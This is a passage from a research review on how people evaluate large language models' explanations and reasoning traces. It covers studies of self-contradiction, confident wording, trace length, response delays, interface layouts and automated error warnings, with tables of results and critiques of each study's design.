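A reader can notice a contradiction and still accept the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation of one paragraph, with links to sources, or with both. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

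| What came with the answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers were more tempting. Explanations made people more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant.

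Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half.

Participants adopted 83.3% of the wrong answers that came with a consistent explanation, about 73% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself and refuted the answer. The contradiction therefore cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, but perhaps did little more. Participants rated the self-contradictory explanations as slightly worse justifications than the consistent ones, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59.

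Contradictions appeared in the explanations for only three questions, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. In this small set, a contradiction was a reliable sign of a wrong answer, because none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one. However, nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had no contradiction either.

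Explanations of ordinary mistakes could contradict themselves even less often. The researchers obtained the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and an explanation that uses accurate figures to support a false claim is likely to contradict itself. If ChatGPT had instead got Brazil's population wrong, its explanation might have been consistent.

In written comments, 28 participants also said they had not followed Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and 29 when it came without sources. People seem to notice a missing explanation much more easily than a missing step within one. Here, a missing explanation was a bad reason for doubt, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to lack one.

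In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a contradiction in a more prominent place, the last line. They gave 24 professionals GPT-5's analyses of 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement relies on a certain assumption. In seven of the analyses, they kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But participants generally accepted the conclusion and caught only 25% to 54% of the wrong responses, depending on length.

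Comparing the last lines of the reasoning with the answer is about the simplest check a reader can make, and it needs no specialist knowledge. These results suggest that many people either skip this check or notice a mismatch and accept the answer anyway.

### Confident and doubtful wording

*Critical or Compliant?* also varied the tone of the reasoning. A hedged version used words such as "might" and "possibly", and a confident one used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that".

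| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording lowered the share of readers who reported an error by 6.5 percentage points compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize less.

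That is probably right, but the table appears to include reasoning with no planted error. When the reasoning was flawed, about 58% of readers on average reported an error, well above all three figures. Part of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The effect was strongest for omissions, so confident wording did hide some real errors. It is less clear how much it harmed readers' ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Hedges such as "might" and "possibly" did little to alert readers, raising the share who reported an error by only 3.4 points over neutral wording.

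A plain statement of doubt seems to have more effect. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and reasoning. Half of the reasoning contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither.

| Version | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
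|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

One sentence about confidence changed the acceptance rate by 12 points, from 84% to 96%, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by eight points. The sentence didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound, since the researchers attached each version of it equally often to sound and flawed reasoning.

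The lower acceptance of flawed reasoning may not have been an improvement. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. A reader who rejected the answer because of that mistake would be wrong. If the other questions followed the same pattern, noticing the flaw made people's decisions slightly worse.

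The study design may explain why wording affected trust here but not in *Critical or Compliant?* Each of the 68 participants saw all three endings, so a doubtful one stood out. Participants in the larger study saw only one text and had nothing to compare it with. A user who reads a hedged trace from an unfamiliar model similarly has little to compare it with.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also found that people trust an answer less when its explanation states doubt. They asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, based on an explanation written after the answer. Estimates were lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure".

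Noticing doubt helps readers only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the probability that the model gave to its own answer, with "I am not sure" on the least probable answers. In this subset, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. However, people did not become more accurate at choosing an answer themselves. They could know that the model was probably wrong without knowing which other answer was right.

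In real traces, nobody adjusts the wording to match the model's chance of being right. Hedging is associated with error in many models, but some models hedge almost everywhere. The difference in tone between right and wrong traces can also be small. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports expressed confidence of 4.55 out of 5 in wrong traces and 4.87 in right ones. A reader who doubts only the traces that sound unsure will therefore accept many wrong answers.

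### Longer text looks more convincing

Readers seem to misinterpret the length of a trace. Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, a pattern that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found in nearly every model it tested, but people appear to find longer text more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues had models present the same answer at three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, typically nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident with a long one. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference that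 could easily be due to chance.

The models' own probabilities were far better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the estimates of people who read ordinary explanations. The probabilities had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. The explanations did not convey the useful information about likely errors that was in the probabilities.

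If people carried their preference for longer text over to traces, length would mislead them. An AUROC of 0.70 for length assumes that the reader trusts the shorter trace more. A reader who judged by length alone and preferred the longer trace would have an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Real readers also use the content, so the preference would reduce their accuracy less than that.

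Confidence may not keep rising with length. The longest explanations in this experiment were about a hundred words, and a trace can be fifty times as long. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, one paragraph of reasoning had about the same effect as three. Fernandes and colleagues found nearly identical trust in a full trace and a summary. Most of the persuasive effect may come from the first few sentences, and the rest may add little besides reading effort.

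Friedman and colleagues found signs of a middle length that works best. They sorted their 15 responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. These are their model's estimates, with the 95% range for the wrong responses:

| Length of response | Wrong responses caught | 95% range | Right responses accepted | Gap in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% | −4 |
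| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% | 35 |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% | 10 |

The gap varies greatly, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. There are only seven wrong responses, two or three per group, so a single easy one could produce the whole advantage for medium length. The researchers also used whatever length GPT-5 wrote for each question, so length and question changed together. The ranges for medium and long responses overlap considerably, and even the "long" responses are very short for a reasoning trace.

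### What people make of a wait

Many users never open the trace and see only how long the model takes. For a given model and setting, a longer wait usually means a longer trace and so a slightly higher chance of error, but people often don't interpret the wait that way.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks, and delayed the first word of every response by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model did no extra work during the wait, yet people rated its responses as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 (5.76). They also rated the responses as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but trust ratings did not differ.

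Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 45% said it made little or no difference to them. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots with a visible thinking display. Its participants also took thinking time as a sign of effort, and some said they trusted the chatbot more as a result. Neither study measured whether people caught errors.

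Readers can think an answer is worse than it is because it appears instantly. The French government's public site compar:IA shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. For some repeated questions, the site randomly showed either a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or a stored answer from the same model, which appeared in full in a fraction of a second. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this random selection to measure how much the display affects visitors' preferences.

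For 265 texts, the same wording had appeared both gradually and all at once and received clear votes each time. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters could also attach comments from a fixed list. When a text appeared at once, they called it incorrect 7 percentage points more often and superficial 12 points more often.

Part of the penalty for stored answers came from the contrast with a rival answer still appearing beside them, but they also drew fewer approving reactions when both answers appeared at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer because of congestion did no better in the votes. This result comes from more than 324,000 conversations, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait.

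The evidence that waiting adds credibility is mixed. People may distrust an answer that seems to have taken no work, but not trust an answer much more because it took a long time. The task probably matters too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also describe research from 2020 in which people judged slow predictions by algorithms to be less accurate, because they thought prediction should be easy for a computer. None of these results shows that people treat a long wait as a sign that a model's reasoning has gone wrong.

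### Repetition, self-correction and training

One person interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) about how they diagnose errors in traces said that they "look for errors in the repetitive thinking process". That is a reasonable strategy, because *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong traces than in right ones of the same length. But other interviewees described long traces as overwhelming, and several struggled to connect the steps once a trace corrected itself or branched, so the passages most worth checking may be the hardest to follow.

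Readers can also take self-correction as a good sign. When Sun and colleagues asked which features of the reasoning had helped most, some participants named the moments when the AI corrected itself. A single correction can repair a mistake, but repeated reversals near the end of a trace are a much worse sign. A reader who finds every self-correction reassuring would miss this difference.

No published experiment appears to have taught people to treat long or hesitant traces as warnings and then tested whether they rejected more wrong answers. Such an experiment would be worth running, and the earlier example of a threshold that flagged 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones illustrates the possible benefit. A reader who rejected every flagged answer and accepted the rest would accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. In the experiment by Palod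 and colleagues, people who read full traces had a gap of 21 points.

A reader who treats a trace's unusual length as a warning sign would need to know how long the model's traces usually are. If the model is seldom wrong, most of the answers she rejected on this basis would be right. Training would therefore have to teach readers to check flagged answers instead of rejecting them, and an experiment would have to measure whether they checked.

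## Layouts designed for checking the reasoning

Designers could make a wrong step easier to find by changing how the reasoning looks on the screen, instead of training readers. Researchers have tested several such layouts, mostly on short, simple problems.

### One problem in six layouts

A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use this problem to illustrate their layouts. It also works for the ones that other researchers have tried:

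| Layout | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain steps | The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. |
| Plan, then solution | "Find each side in inches, convert to feet, multiply", followed by the steps above |
| Subproblems | How wide is the room? 5 feet. How long is it? 10 feet. Given those sides, what is the area? 50 square feet. (Each answer comes with its working.) |
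| Template | A general method for finding areas, then the same method with these numbers filled in |
| Graph | Boxes for "10 tiles" and "6 inches", with arrows to "60 inches" and then "5 feet", a matching branch for the length, and arrows from both branches to "50 square feet" |
| Interactive walk-through | The plain steps one at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back, next to the question |

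Suppose the model converts 60 inches into 6 feet and gets an area of 60 square feet. In plain steps, the error is in the first sentence. In the graph, it is on the arrow between two boxes, which a reader can check without following the rest. With a plan, the reader first sees a correct description of the method, which may make her less careful with the numbers. With subproblems, "6 feet" appears both as the answer to one question and as a starting fact in another, so she might blame the wrong step.

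### Plain steps and more structured layouts

Lim and colleagues tested six layouts on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the traces, which dealt with school arithmetic, factual questions or logic puzzles and averaged about four steps. The researchers planted one mistake in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. For this test, each participant saw one problem in all six layouts, some with a mistake and some without. They had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

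| Layout | Found the faulty step, among people who picked one | Found it, among everyone shown an error | False alarms | Votes for "most helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
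| Subproblems | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

(A false alarm is any response to a correct trace other than "no error". Five people saw no difference in helpfulness.)

In every layout, 92–96% of responses to a flawed trace reported a problem, and the layouts differed mainly in whether readers could say where it was. Readers were much better at locating the problem with plain steps than with the plan. A rough calculation suggests that this difference is unlikely to be chance, even after counting people who didn't pick a step. The difference in false alarms was only two people compared with five, so it could easily be chance.

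The result also rests on very few mistakes. The plain-steps and plan layouts each had only six flawed traces, so a single obvious or obscure mistake could have changed the percentages noticeably. GPT-5 wrote a separate trace for each layout from a different prompt, so the wording and amount of detail changed along with the layout.

Lim and colleagues conclude that more structure doesn't always help people evaluate reasoning. That seems right, but their results don't show that simpler layouts are generally better. Among people who picked a step, subproblems scored nearly as well as plain steps, while the direct answer, the simplest layout, scored much worse. The direct answer's score doesn't mean much, though, because it has few steps to choose from. The two layouts with the lowest scores, the plan and the template, both put a general description before the working. Readers may have skimmed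 the working because the description looked sound, or blamed the description for a mistake in the working, but the experiment doesn't show which. With the plan, none of the 12 people who found the faulty step also identified the type of mistake, compared with 10 of 21 with plain steps.

The plan was the most popular layout, but only by two votes. The mismatch between what people liked and what helped them was much clearer when they were asked which layout made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Sixteen people chose the plan, 15 chose subproblems, and only four chose plain steps.

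Because participants saw the same problem six times, they could compare a flawed version with a correct one. Ordinary users can't do this, so the 92–96% detection rate is probably higher than they would achieve.

### Graphs and walk-throughs

Zhou and colleagues found that some kinds of structure help. They gave 125 undergraduates ten explanations each of school arithmetic problems. Each student saw only one of four layouts: ordinary text, a step-by-step walk-through, a version written like computer code, or a graph. All four presented the same reasoning. Each explanation had four to seven steps, and the planted errors came from an existing collection.

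| Layout | Explanations judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Walk-through | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than text on both accuracy measures. With the graph, people judged about one more explanation in ten correctly than with text and worked about seven seconds faster, but no difference in time between any two layouts was statistically significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for judgments, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error in at least two places. The separate comparisons with text have their own figures and are more useful.

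Nine of the ten explanations were wrong, so someone who called every explanation wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the graph group. The judgment scores therefore can't show whether the graph made people better at telling correct explanations from wrong ones or just more suspicious. The faulty-step scores are better evidence, because a reader who was only suspicious wouldn't know which step to pick. On that measure, the graph group scored 19 points higher than the text group.

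Much of the improvement may come from features the three interactive layouts share, rather than from the graph itself. All three put the question beside the explanation, summarised the key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour, and the differences among them were not significant. Changing only when the reasoning appears seems to do little. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, trust and acceptance did not differ significantly between reasoning shown after a delay and reasoning shown only on request.

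The studies by Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. A graph rearranges steps the reader already has to check, while a plan or template adds text to read before those steps. Adding text can be worthwhile if it gives the reader reasons for doubt, as the two-sided explanations tested by Palod and colleagues were meant to do, but a correct plan does not provide such reasons.

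### Traces rewritten for users

Schröppel went further and changed how the model writes its reasoning. He prompts the model to divide its solution into self-contained steps, each of which states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result. The user can click on part of a step to see which earlier parts it depends on. If she finds a mistake, she can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

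For the tile problem, a step might read, "Goal: find the width in feet. Given: 10 tiles of 6 inches each. Result: 60 inches, which is 5 feet." The reader doesn't have to look back for the size of a tile, but the text is longer. On school arithmetic problems, the model's output was about three times as long as its ordinary step-by-step solutions, partly because of formatting tags that users don't see.

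In the experiment, 37 people saw these rewritten traces, while a comparison group, the 43 people mentioned earlier, saw ordinary step-by-step solutions. Each person judged four solutions by Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong, and could give feedback to correct any that seemed wrong. The wrong solutions contained the model's own mistakes, not planted ones.

| Average result | Rewritten trace | Ordinary trace |
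|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected (among people who spotted at least one) | 36% | 60% |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |

People found the rewritten traces significantly more useful and easier to use, but they did not judge or correct the solutions any better. Both performance measures were lower with the rewritten traces, though not significantly. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the clearer structure.

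Only 13 of the 37 people with rewritten traces (about 35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones (about 56%) recognised at least one of their two wrong solutions, and the correction figures cover only these people. This gap could also be chance, but it directly measures error detection, and it favours the ordinary trace.

By the same counts, readers caught at most 35% of wrong solutions with rewritten traces and at most 56% with ordinary ones. These limits assume that everyone who caught one wrong solution also caught the other.

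### A warning in place of the trace

Another approach is to have software examine the trace and show users only a warning, so they wouldn't need to read thousands of words or know how long the model's traces usually are.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, propose a measure that could serve as such a warning. It tests whether the model would still reach the same answer if it restarted from different points in its own reasoning:

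1. The model solves the problem once in the usual way.
2. Software splits the trace wherever words such as "wait", "alternatively" or "hmm" suggest a change of direction.
3. The model restarts after the first piece, then after the first two pieces, and so on, and works through to an answer each time.
4. The software collects the answers and measures how much they differ.

The measure of scatter is entropy. If *p(a)* is the share of restarts that end in answer *a*, then

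*H* = −Σ *p(a)* log₂ *p(a)*.

Suppose the model restarts eight times on the tile problem. If all eight answers are 50, the entropy is 0. If four are 50, two are 60, one is 72 and one is 7,200, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75. The most common answer is 50 in both cases, but the higher entropy in the second case would be a reason to check it.

Hammoud and colleagues tried this on AIME competition problems with seven open models of between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Average entropy was lower for problems a model had originally answered correctly than for those it had answered wrongly. But an average doesn't show how many errors a warning would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The comparison is also between different problems, so some of the entropy may reflect their difficulty.

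The restarts can also improve the answer. Using the most common answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, or four problems out of 30. Hammoud and colleagues say they never saw this replace a right answer with a wrong one. But in one test, a model's accuracy fell by nearly seven points, so it must have happened at least twice.

Restarting could miss errors that occur early in the trace. Every later restart includes the early mistake, so the model may keep reaching the same wrong answer. The low entropy would then make that answer look reliable. Scalena and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer within the first quarter of its trace. For such a model, most restarts might agree whether the answer was right or wrong. Asking the question again from the beginning avoids this problem, although the model can still repeat its mistake. Asking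 again also takes less computation, because a trace with 100 changes of direction would need about 100 restarts.

Hammoud and colleagues suggest that products could show users this measure, but they did not test it with users. Research on showing confidence gives some reason for caution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. A warning is most useful to someone who has another way to check the answer, such as a calculator, a reference book or a colleague.

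### From one planted slip to thousands of words

The best results in these experiments come from short traces with planted errors. This design is practical because the researchers know exactly where the error is and participants can finish in a reasonable time. Researchers who study traces also have to limit the length. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) left out the longest traces to keep the annotators' workload manageable, and the remaining 104 still came to 3,943 segments.

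But real traces are often far longer. One mathematics trace in *When the Chain Breaks* has 97 steps. A reader who picked a step at random would find the faulty one 25% of the time in a four-step trace and about 1% of the time in the 97-step trace. Readers don't pick at random, but they have to decide where to look in a long trace, while they can check every step of a short one.

Planting an error also affects which problems people see. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six layouts, which ruled out about four fifths of the candidates. A model's natural errors are more likely on problems that are hard for it, and these may be hard for the user too. The planted error is also the only one in the trace, while a natural trace can contain several, some of which the model later corrects or never uses.

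Researchers also choose which kinds of error to plant, and some kinds are much easier to find than others, for software as well as for people. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns long traces into layered graphs and flags likely errors. They tested it on planted errors because natural ones are very unevenly spread across types. Using the best of five models, the tool found 86% of errors in arithmetic or notation but only 48% of logical errors. If logical errors are more common among natural errors than among planted ones, the overall score will overstate how well the tool finds natural errors.

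Schröppel's experiment can be roughly compared with the study by Zhou and colleagues because both used problems from the same collection. Schröppel's readers detected at most 56% of natural errors in ordinary step-by-step text. The text group in the other study judged 73.5% of explanations correctly, and nearly all the explanations it saw contained planted errors. The difference is consistent with natural errors being harder to spot, but one study recruited people online while the other tested students in class, and readers who see one wrong explanation after another may become more suspicious.

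*When the Chain Breaks* tested a layout on long traces with natural errors. Its interface marks suspicious steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them. The 16 people who tried it rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text.

On average across 13 traces (2,030 sentences in total), the software caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it marked red were wrong. That second figure ranged from 5% to 79% for individual traces. Nearly half of the false alarms occurred because the software misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that relied on it. A user would have far fewer sentences to check than in the full trace, but would still have to reject most of the flags.

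One test case shows why a natural error can be hard to locate. DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. Early in its trace, it gave some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later it repeated them as facts, without having checked anything, and based its answer on them. It also collected figures for another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison. A reader who started near the end would see no sign of doubt, and she couldn't mark the missing comparison as a wrong step because the trace has no step for it.

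Even a reader who knows where to look may be unable to tell whether the reasoning failed. *ARBOR* (2026) describes software that flags failures in long traces, including cases where the model abandons an approach that could have worked. Four language-technology researchers reviewed flagged steps together with the surrounding text. They reached a decision on 176 flags and confirmed 110 of them (63%). For 11 abandoned approaches, some of them flagged by a simpler method, they couldn't tell from the text whether the approach would have worked.
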